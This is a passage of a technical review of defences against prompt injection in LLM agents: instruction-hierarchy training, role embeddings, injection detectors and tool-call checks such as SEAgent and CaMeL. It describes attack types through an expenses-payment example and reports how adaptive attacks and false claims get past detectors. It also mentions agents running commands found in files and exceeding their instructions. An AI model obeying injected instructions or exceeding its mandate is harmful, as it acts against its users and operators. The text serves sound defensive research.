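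A model that ignored every lower-ranking instruction would pass all these exercises and be useless. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, therefore define the hierarchy so that compatible instructions survive. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. Going from the highest role to the lowest:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

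If an employee asks for a short answer, the model can satisfy both the employee and the operator, so it should follow the request. It should disregard a request for an unapproved payment of £4,800, because no reply would satisfy both.

This rule, read literally, would let a document add a task. An instruction in an invoice to email out the staff list doesn't contradict a request to check a claim, so the assistant could do both in one reply. Tool results therefore need a stricter rule than user messages do.

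### The 2024 proposal

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) applied such a rule when they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore every instruction on a web page or in a tool result.

To train the model on compatible user instructions, a request such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish was split into parts across different messages. The model learned to reply as if the whole request had come from the system message. When instructions conflicted, it learned to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it could not proceed that way.

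Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. Training worked much better than a system message explaining the hierarchy. However, the trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

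### IH-Challenge

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions can go wrong. A model may choose the right instruction but fail because the task is difficult. A language model acting as grader may misjudge a subtle conflict. The model in training may also learn to refuse everything because doing so earns a high score.

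Guo and colleagues designed their training set around these problems. The tasks are easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or writing valid JSON, and a short program grades each reply. Some tasks combine two to six rules. In others, the model must find a value in a message and report it in a fixed format. In a further group, the model is penalised for refusing a request that looks forbidden but that the system message allows, for instance by stating that a password isn't confidential.

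The researchers left a blank in each task for the hostile message. During training, an attacking model proposed a message, tried it on the current version of the model being trained, read the grader's verdict and revised the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answered the final message several times, and the program scored the answers. As that model improved, the attacker had to find messages that were harder to resist.

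OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. The first five rows of the table show the share of tests in which the model resisted the attack or followed the higher-ranking instruction.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System against user, in conversations written by human attackers | 84% | 95% |
| System against developer, same source | 86% | 86% |
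| OpenAI's internal injection test, with a fixed set of attacks | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections in tool results | 88% | 91% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| Score for the response style users prefer | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The attacks in the internal injection test try to make an agent send malicious emails or take other harmful actions. GPT-5-Mini-R also did better against a fake system message that gave authority to the attacker, a strategy the researchers had kept out of training. The last two rows show slightly worse performance in ordinary conversation.

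The tasks that penalise refusals were essential, though a developer who measured only robustness would have left them out. Without them, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score on harmless requests that resemble attacks fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks, with a bounty for success, and let them revise each attempt. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Training therefore made attacks considerably harder, but persistent attackers still sometimes succeeded. When the researchers trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of GPT-5-Mini-R, its success rate started low but climbed steadily.

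### The conflict missing from both training sets

NVIDIA's HieraSuite, also from 2026, contains compatible and conflicting pairs of system and user messages. Its developers use a hierarchy of scoring criteria to improve the replies, then apply supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues found that both HieraSuite and IH-Challenge lacked one type of conflict.

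They divide a task into goals, which state what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how. In "summarise this paper in exactly three bullets", the summary is the goal and the number of bullets is a constraint. The existing sets contain conflicts between two constraints, such as asking for both three bullets and five, and between a constraint and a goal, such as forbidding the model to reveal a PIN and then requesting it. Neither set contains goal-goal conflicts, in which two sources ask for different tasks. Goal redirection creates this kind of conflict when an attacker uses it to replace the user's task.

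Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues built harmless examples from 99 simple text operations. Each example has a system message and a user message, and each message contains an instruction to process the other. In one example, the system instruction is to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct reply is the user's sentence, unaltered, inside tags, and the incorrect reply is the system's sentence with its upper and lower case swapped. Small programs carried out both operations, so the researchers had exact correct and incorrect replies without needing a human or model to judge them. Pairing the operations in both orders and removing unusable cases left 9,544 examples.

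They trained Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma4-12B, two small open-weight models, with direct preference optimisation. For a prompt x and a reply y, the method compares the trained model's probability π(y|x) with that of a frozen copy of the original model:

r(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π_original(y|x)]

Training lowers the following loss, where y⁺ is the correct reply, y⁻ the incorrect one, and σ a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1:

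loss = −log σ(β [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])

At the start, both values of r are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at the study's value of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49 if the correct reply becomes ten times as likely as before and the incorrect one a tenth as likely. The loss depends on the difference between the two values of r, so the model learns to avoid the incorrect reply as well as to write the correct one.

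The researchers measured the effect by dividing each model's performance under conflict by its performance on the same kind of task without a conflict. A model that succeeds 80% of the time normally and 60% under conflict has a conflict resistance rate of 75%. The test conflicts were unlike the training examples and came from four benchmarks, including IH-Benchmark.

| Change in percentage points | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-12B |
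|---|---|---|
| Goal-goal training: conflict resistance | +34.3 | +19.4 |
| Goal-goal training: tasks without conflicts | +1.7 | −1.1 |
| Goal-goal examples added to HieraSuite examples: conflict resistance | +18.0 | +10.5 |
| Goal-goal examples added to HieraSuite examples: tasks without conflicts | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The first two rows compare the trained models with the originals, and the last two compare them with models trained only on 6,306 examples from HieraSuite. The gains extended to tool use, although the training included no tool calls. When asked to analyse a code repository, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command it found in one of the repository's files. After goal-goal training, the model summarised the repository and asked before running anything.

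The comparison with HieraSuite is biased towards the new examples because adding them made the training set two and a half times as large, and the study had no version with an equal number of extra HieraSuite examples. Some of the improvements of 18.0 and 10.5 points may come from more training of any kind. The improvement over the original models doesn't have this problem, but it may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the training, which the researchers did not test. They also saw some overcorrection, with a few models doing better on a task when instructions conflicted than when they didn't.

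### SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

A narrower approach trains a model to ignore all instructions in data. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) hid an instruction from one ordinary exercise in the data of another. For example, a request for a program that tests for prime numbers also contained a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred reply contained the program, and the rejected reply answered the question.

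Earlier training of this kind had used only the preferred replies. Making a good reply more likely doesn't necessarily make a particular bad reply unlikely, because a language model has many other replies to choose from. SecAlign trained on both preferred and bad replies, and reduced the success rate of hand-written injections to 0%. It kept the rate mostly below 10% for attacks that used the model's internal values to search for effective wording.

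*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that applying SecAlign to a larger agent, built on Llama-3.3-70B, cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had placed every training injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction it read. In an agent's context, that was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty reply. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0%, but this is weak evidence of security because the model so often did nothing.

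Meta-SecAlign places about half the training injections at the beginning of the data. It also uses example replies that the model itself generated before training, because training on another model's replies teaches it a different writing style as well as security. Attacks on InjecAgent succeeded 28.5% of the time when the model trained on GPT-5's replies, compared with 0.5% when it trained on its own.

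| Model | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, original | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 89.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 87.6% | 2.2% |

The Qwen result is more typical than the Llama model's higher completion rate, which arose because training happened to stop the Llama model from repeating tool calls or failing to issue them. In all these tests, the harness also repeated the user's request after the tool results, which gives some protection by itself.

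Training a model to ignore commands in data can also make it better at processing text that contains them. The Meta-SecAlign version of Llama correctly rephrased sentences containing commands 78.9% of the time when asked to, compared with 19.8% for the original model. An expenses assistant would need this skill to summarise a supplier's payment instructions without following them.

### Marking the source of every token

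All these methods rely on markers around each message to show where it came from. Role embeddings instead put that information into every token. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model first assigns to a token, and a word normally has the same embedding in a system message as in an invoice. *Instructional Segment Embedding* describes a method that adds learned numbers to each token's embedding to indicate its priority level.

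*ASIDE* (2025) uses a fixed rule instead. It divides the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Each word in the invoice therefore enters the model with a different embedding from the same word in the operator's rules. A supplier can't undo the rotation by typing an imitation system marker, because the supplier's text doesn't determine which tokens count as data.

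The model still has to learn what the extra signal means. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines priority embeddings, new message markers and preference training on five levels of authority. Its roughly 8,700 preference examples include 1,000 with at least three conflicts and 2,000 to discourage needless refusals.

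Role embeddings and hierarchy training both depend on the harness labelling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* points out that training gives privileged text more influence, which makes a labelling mistake more dangerous. If the harness copied an invoice into a system message, a well-trained model would follow instructions in the invoice more faithfully than an untrained one.

### Tracking sources or recognising attacks

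Training has practical advantages over a separate security check. Meta-SecAlign adds no computation once the model is in use, and an operator doesn't have to list every harmless request a user might make. Some other training methods do add computation. For example, in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues train a model to reason about how a request relates to higher-ranking instructions before it answers. Guo and colleagues criticise that training set for including difficult tasks and fixed attacks, and consider it more likely to cause needless refusals.

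The more serious concern, which three results suggest, is that models can learn to recognise the attacks in their training data without learning to track where text came from. SecAlign taught the model a rule about position that worked in training but failed in an agent. In the toy experiments of Edelman and colleagues, training against misleading content left models vulnerable to false structure. On NTBench, Meta-SecAlign's 70B model resisted nearly all the fixed targets but often followed near ones.

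Commercial models are similarly uneven. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested four older ones, placing the hostile text in the result of a dummy tool. Of the two newest, GPT-5 fell for 0.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and Gemini 3 Pro for 2.3%. On SEP, a set of about 9,100 ordinary requests that each hide a different harmless instruction, the rates were 52.6% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap has several possible causes, since SEP counts a success if any of six wordings works and a model has less reason to resist a harmless instruction. Even so, a low rate on familiar agent attacks doesn't establish that a model generally ignores instructions in data.

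Attackers who can study a model's internal values do even better. One attack uses those values to adjust a string of characters over as many as 500 rounds. It made the original Llama-3.3-70B begin its reply with a word the attacker chose in 98.1% of 208 cases. The rate was 53.8% with SecAlign and 47.1% with Meta-SecAlign. An outsider can't run this attack directly on a closed model, whose internal values are secret, but the result shows that training doesn't guarantee protection. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues themselves say that prompt injection remains unsolved.

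### Rankings, facts and identities

Each method protects against some of the four attacks and leaves others open.

| Method | Attacks it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IH-Challenge | System override, and goal redirection that contradicts a higher instruction | Added tasks that contradict nothing |
| HieraSuite | System override and goal redirection by a user | Conflicts with tool results, which its examples don't contain |
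| Goal-goal training | Goal redirection that replaces the task, and system override | Small changes to the correct task, which the study did not test |
| SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign | System override and goal redirection in documents and tool results | Attacks typed by the user |
| Role embeddings | System override through forged messages | False records inside correctly labelled data |

Context poisoning and permission escalation are missing from the middle column because ranking instructions doesn't establish whether a statement is true. If a note states that the manager has approved the £4,800 claim and includes a command to pay at once, a trained model may ignore the command but still treat the claim as approved. Role embeddings would mark the note as data, but they would mark a genuine approval record the same way. The message from the false finance director has the user role whoever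 wrote it. The operator's rules let a director approve the payment, so a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly could still pay the claim.

An operator can make some of these lies conflict with the system message by adding rules about evidence to it. One rule could be that only the approvals database can establish an approval, and another that only the login record can establish who is asking. A claim of approval or identity in a chat message or attachment would then contradict a system rule, and hierarchy training would give the model a reason to reject it. The model would still need access to the real records, and it could mistake a fake database result for a real one.

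## Detector trials: recognising an attack before the agent acts

A model trained on the instruction hierarchy can still act on a false claim of approval or identity. Operators can add a detector, a separate check that flags signs of an attack before the agent acts. A text detector reads each message or document before it enters the context. An activation detector reads the model's internal values, such as its hidden states, while the model processes the context. An action detector compares each tool call the model proposes with the user's request.

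The four attacks leave different signs in the £4,800 expenses claim.

| Attack | In the text | In the activations | In the proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| System override | A claimed change of policy, or imitation markers | Document text that registers as someone else's message | A payment, if the user asked only for a check |
| Goal redirection | Wording that gives the agent a task | The same, if the text imitates the user | A payment, if the user asked only for a check |
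| Context poisoning | Often none | Probably none, if the note registers as ordinary data | None, if the payment fits the request |
| Permission escalation | A claim of rank, which honest messages also contain | No role mismatch, because a user really did type it | None, if the impostor asked for the payment |

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that do. Lowering the threshold tends to increase both.

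Suppose 100 of a million inputs are hostile, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. It raises 95 real alarms. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 inputs, which is 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 alarms in total, fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of hostile inputs, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Catching every attack would add only five real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless inputs.

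False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless documents and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 18.2%.

### Text detectors on real tool results

*Passing the Test You Trained On* compared 15 text detectors on the kind of text an agent reads. The study used two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. To get harmless examples, it ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model or an attacker. It then planted attacks in the same environments and ran the calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains attacks inserted into emails, tables and code.

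The first column of figures shows false alarms at each detector's default threshold. The others show detection rates with the threshold adjusted so that 1% of harmless inputs raise an alarm.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
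| Sheltron | 10.6% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it would also have blocked 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks when no attacker was present. One of the results it flagged was a plain confirmation that a password had been updated.

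Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions used on τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as text inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose wording was in its training set and 55.8% of the others, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. The study's audit found none of the benchmarks' attack text in Horizon-Labs's training set, but that set did contain other instructions planted in documents and tool results.

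False-alarm rates were more consistent. Detectors that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, but their false-alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict their rates on either benchmark. An operator can therefore get a useful indication of a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on a few thousand of the agent's own harmless tool results. The rate also depends on the detector's settings. Sheltron flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench results when the text was labelled only as coming from an "other" source, and 4.4% when it was labelled as a tool result.

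### False facts with no suspicious wording

Text detectors look for features such as commands to the model, claims of new rules and imitation formatting. These features are most common in system override and crude goal redirection, but a false statement may have none of them.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested an agent whose long-term memory system screened each new entry for injections. On a separate test, the screen caught 83.2% of indirect injections and flagged 1.5% of harmless texts that contained typical attack words. Karunanidhi then added 360 false memories in plain language, such as a conversation stating that the user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20. The screen rejected none of them. The false memories made up only 1.2% of the stored material, but the agent's share of correct answers fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

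To reject the false number, the screen would have needed the true one for comparison. Similarly, to reject a false note that a manager has approved a claim, it would need a record of whether the manager had approved it.

Choi and colleagues suggest training detectors on fake tool outputs and forged sender details. This might help a detector catch a false record formatted as a database result, but not an ordinary false sentence, which has no imitation formatting to detect.

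### A control in the same template

Activation detectors could in principle detect an attack with unfamiliar wording if it changes the model's internal state in a familiar way. But a detector can also score well by responding to an incidental difference between the attacks and the harmless examples. If every attack in a test is in a form with "task" and "content" fields, and the harmless examples are plain paragraphs, the detector only has to recognise the form. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which many of the features classifiers relied on were shortcuts of this kind.

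Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, removed that shortcut by putting 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless documents into the same template. The system message, field names and order were identical, and only the contents differed. They then compared five ways of reading two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

Their measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the detector ranks every attack above every harmless input.

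With the matched control, overall AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. The method that scored best on Qwen (0.836) scored worst on Gemma (0.683). Gupta and Tembey report no comparison between matched and mismatched templates, so it's unclear how much higher the same detectors would have scored with mismatched harmless text.

AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that would produce far too many alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, giving Sheltron the user's request raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 20.1% to 9.0%.

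### Detecting an attack's presence or its influence

Gupta and Tembey also separated the attacks that changed the model's response from those that failed. Each figure below is the AUROC for one of these groups against the same 1,000 harmless documents.

| Method and what it reads | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield: state at the end of the prompt, trained to separate clean from injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
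| J-Lens: attack-related concepts in the hidden states | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker: attention moving from the task to the outside content | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe: how far outside content registers as a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe: state just before the reply, trained on whether a tool result contained an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

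PIShield and J-Lens were better at spotting attacks that failed than attacks that succeeded. On Gemma, J-Lens was barely better than guessing for the successful ones. A good overall score can therefore come mostly from attacks that would have done no harm. The detectors may do better on failed attacks because a blatant injection produces a strong signal inside the model and is also easy for the model to reject.

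The other three methods were better at spotting successful attacks, perhaps because they measure how much the outside text influences the response. The evidence for this explanation is weaker on Gemma, where 234 of the 569 successful attacks had failed until the researchers added a passage presenting the instruction as authoritative, and a detector could have responded to that passage instead. On Qwen, only 53 of the 800 successful attacks had this addition, and the pattern still held. Differences in length or subject could also contribute to it.

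The study judged written responses, not tool calls. *The Agent Knew* (2026) used the models' activations to identify tool calls that an injection had caused on AgentDojo. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless calls, its detector caught 88% of injected calls on one model and 89% on another, but a system that blocked that many harmless calls would be hard to use. Screening the agents' written reasoning would have caught fewer injected calls, because the agents treated the injected text as the user's instruction. One of the models, gpt-oss, mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the injected calls.

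### Role probes trained on random text

The harness has a record of each message's true role, so a detector can compare that with the role the model seems to assign it. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a quoted passage. This identified every injection in one test, but when they added a line to the injections telling the model how to answer, detection fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

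They then used role probes, classifiers that estimate a text's apparent role from the model's hidden states. They trained the probes on artificial conversations that contained no attacks, only genuine message markers and random tokens in place of words. Random text has no style, so the probes couldn't learn to associate short requests with users or structured data with tool output.

In use, the probe scores how strongly each token in a tool result registers as text from outside a tool. The detector raises an alarm if any score is high enough. Because the highest score decides the outcome, an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text.

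On each of the two models, the probes caught more than 99% of role-spoofing attacks with no false alarms. The detection rate covers only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. The harmless examples included AgentDojo runs, the researchers' own simulated tasks and ordinary agent conversations. In another test, with a fixed threshold, the probes flagged all 1,000 injected conversations and none of the 1,000 clean ones. They also caught the injections that the direct question had failed to detect.

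Even a result of zero false alarms in 1,000 has a 95% confidence interval that runs up to 0.4%, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million inputs. The tests also didn't include an attacker who optimised injections against the probes.

Probes trained on single messages of real text, following Ye and colleagues, did worse even after Edelman and colleagues picked the best of more than 100 versions for each model. Probes trained directly on injections also did worse. Probes that learned the role of text seem to have carried over to new attacks better than those that learned what known attacks look like.

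The method can't detect an attack unless the text imitates a different role. If an invoice contains a notice that the £500 limit has changed, or a false statement that the manager has approved the claim, the probes may correctly classify it as text from a tool. They can't detect a counterfeit result from the approvals database, because its apparent role and its true role are both "tool". They also can't detect a junior employee claiming to be the finance director, because the message does come from the user. The probes distinguish tool text from user and assistant text, so an operator would need a different probe to catch a user imitating a system message.

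All these methods need access to the model's internal values. A company running an open-weight model has that access, but a customer using a closed model over the internet normally depends on the provider to install the detector.

### Comparing actions with the request

Goal redirection makes an agent's actions depart from the user's request. An action detector looks for this mismatch, but it can also flag legitimate steps by mistake. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a detector that checks each step against the user's intent. In 100 runs without any injection, it wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.52%. It also correctly flagged another 25 steps where the agents had departed from the user's intent without being attacked.

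Anthropic uses an action detector in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces many requests for the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the detector is a language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they may contain hostile text, and the agent's explanations because they might lead the detector to allow a bad action.

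The detector works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and flags 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged calls and cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second stage also clears some dangerous calls. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

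Hiding tool results from the detector protects it but also limits what it can check. For example, it couldn't detect that hostile text had raised a payment from £430 to £480, because the correct figure is in the claim, which is hidden from it. Giving it the claim would expose it to the same text that misled the agent.

Context poisoning can get past even an action detector that sees the data because, as Choi and colleagues point out, the agent is still doing the user's task. Permission escalation can also get past it if the impostor asks for the payment directly.

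Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the detector with human approval. Among 1,053 paid testers shown one dangerous command during a coding session, 13.6% refused it, while the detector blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the result suggests that human approval is a weak baseline for judging the detector.

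In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The detector's contribution is hard to judge, because the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, and attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models even without the extra safeguards. In another exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks intended to get past the detector, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

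### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most of them at success rates above 90%. A detection rate from a fixed test set therefore measures how well a detector handles the attacks in that set. For an attacker who can keep revising a message, that rate is closer to a best case than to an estimate, so a 99% detection rate doesn't mean the attacker has a 1% chance of success.

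Fixed tests are still useful for ruling out detectors. A detector that misses familiar attacks is unlikely to stop new ones, and flagging a third of harmless tool results makes a detector impractical no matter how many attacks it catches. False-alarm rates on ordinary work don't depend on the attacker's skill, although they can change when the agent gets new tools or data.

Detectors can stop copied and opportunistic attacks, such as the recycled phrases that make up most of the injections found on public web pages. They can also record suspicious inputs for investigators, which helps an operator notice when someone is testing variations of the same message.

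Because many alarms will be false, the response to one should be easy to reverse. When Anthropic's text detector flags a tool result, the harness adds a warning to the context instead of deleting the result. When the action detector blocks a call, the agent can try another approach, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The expenses assistant could send a flagged claim to an employee for review. Even if no detector raises an alarm, the payment system still has to check the approval, because a well-written false claim may show no signs of an attack.

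## Trials of checks on tool calls outside the model

A payment system that looks up approvals itself can block the £4,800 claim even when an attacker has completely deceived the model. The same principle can apply to every tool, with the model free to propose any action and separate software deciding whether it runs. Training and detection make bad tool calls less likely, and a check outside the model limits the damage from those that still occur.

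### Authorising each call against a policy

The simplest check sits in the harness, between the model's request and the tool. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The agent requests a tool call, and the harness holds it.
2. The software works out what the call would do. The tool's name isn't enough, because the same command-line tool can list a folder or send a password to a stranger.
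3. It adds what it knows about the session, such as whether the agent has read untrusted content.
4. Fixed rules then allow the call, block it or send it to a person for review.

This is the second of two layers. The first scans incoming text for suspicious phrases and passes its findings to the second, which makes the decision.

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine, with live test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tested 169 attacks with goals such as making the agent transfer the cryptocurrency, turn off the firewall or forward private emails. Without the defence, attack success rates ranged from 10.7% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks sent through a group chat always worked on all five models tested, partly because OpenClaw gave every group member's messages the user role.

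The researchers tested the defence only with GPT-5.3-Codex. It reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% (46 successful attacks) to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls to review and blocked one. These interruptions affected at most about 7% of the tasks.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules for the resources their attacks targeted. They also counted a call as intercepted if it went to a person for review, and a real reviewer might approve it. The ordinary tasks made little use of the tools that the seven rules restricted, so a company with more sensitive resources would likely see more interruptions.

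### Using a second model as the checker

Fixed rules are poor at judging whether an email fits what the user asked for. In AgentVisor, Ying and colleagues use a second model to make that judgement. It receives the operator's rules, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history of earlier calls, but never the raw text of an email or web page, so hostile instructions there can't reach it directly.

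The second model checks whether the operator's rules permit the tool, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If a call fails this audit, the agent receives an explanation and revises the call once. The harness then runs the revised call without auditing it again.

With GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, no direct injection succeeded against AgentVisor. AgentVisor also cut the success rate of the most effective wording of indirect injection from 45.14% to 0.69%. The other six wordings tested on AgentDojo rarely succeeded even without a defence, which left little room for improvement.

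Each of the three checks contributed to the result. Direct injections succeeded 38.95% of the time without the check on permitted tools. Indirect injections succeeded 13.33% of the time without the check on the user's goal and 8.89% of the time without the check on arguments.

Ying and colleagues report an average utility loss of 1.45% with GPT-4o, averaging a fall of 2.9 points on simple language tasks and no change on AgentDojo. Ordinary tasks took about 1.4 times as long. The revision step matters most for usefulness. Under direct injection, the agent completed 85.56% of the users' tasks when it could revise failed calls, but none when the harness only blocked them. Because the checker is a language model, these measured rates are not guaranteed.

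### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, an operator sets rules centrally, and individual users and programs can't waive them. Ji and colleagues applied the idea to agents in a system called SEAgent. It uses labels instead of a judgement about each message:

1. The operator labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive it is. Further labels record whether its results are trustworthy and whether they contain personal data. Agents and databases also get labels.
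2. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of how information could have moved between users, agents, tools and databases.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with its policies. One policy blocks a path from an untrusted external source to a tool that can make moderately or highly sensitive changes.
4. The first matching policy decides whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user. If no policy matches, the call runs.

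The wildcards in these policies also cover indirect paths. If an untrusted search agent asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open a door, SEAgent follows the path through both agents and blocks the call. This addresses the confused deputy problem without analyzing the wording of the request.

In the January 2026 trial, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. No attack succeeded on InjecAgent either, including on a version in which the researchers placed the hostile text in a database.

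Ji and colleagues measured the loss in performance on other benchmarks. On API-Bank, a set of tool-use tasks, the share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29% with SEAgent's memory component switched on. They also ran tests with several agents but enforced no policies in them, so those results don't show how much legitimate work the policies would block.

Labels can also be too coarse. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then recorded health data or booked an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so attackers could again use its pages to attack the agent.

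The expenses assistant has the same problem. If the operator labels claims as untrusted external content and payments as highly sensitive, SEAgent's policy blocks every payment, even approved ones, after the assistant has opened a claim. If the operator labels claims as trusted, the policy no longer blocks payments for false claims. The operator would need a narrower rule that depends on the approval record.

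SEAgent is also permissive by default. A newly installed tool runs without restriction until someone writes a policy that covers it, and users can choose to always allow a pattern that SEAgent has flagged.

### Separating the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) settles the possible sequences of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

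1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program. It never sees the results of tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
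5. Before a tool call runs, a policy checks the tags on its arguments and allows or denies the call.

For the expenses claim, the plan might be:

```
claim = open_claim(number)
approval = look_up_approval(number)
if approval is valid: pay(number)
else: reply("A manager must approve this claim first")
```

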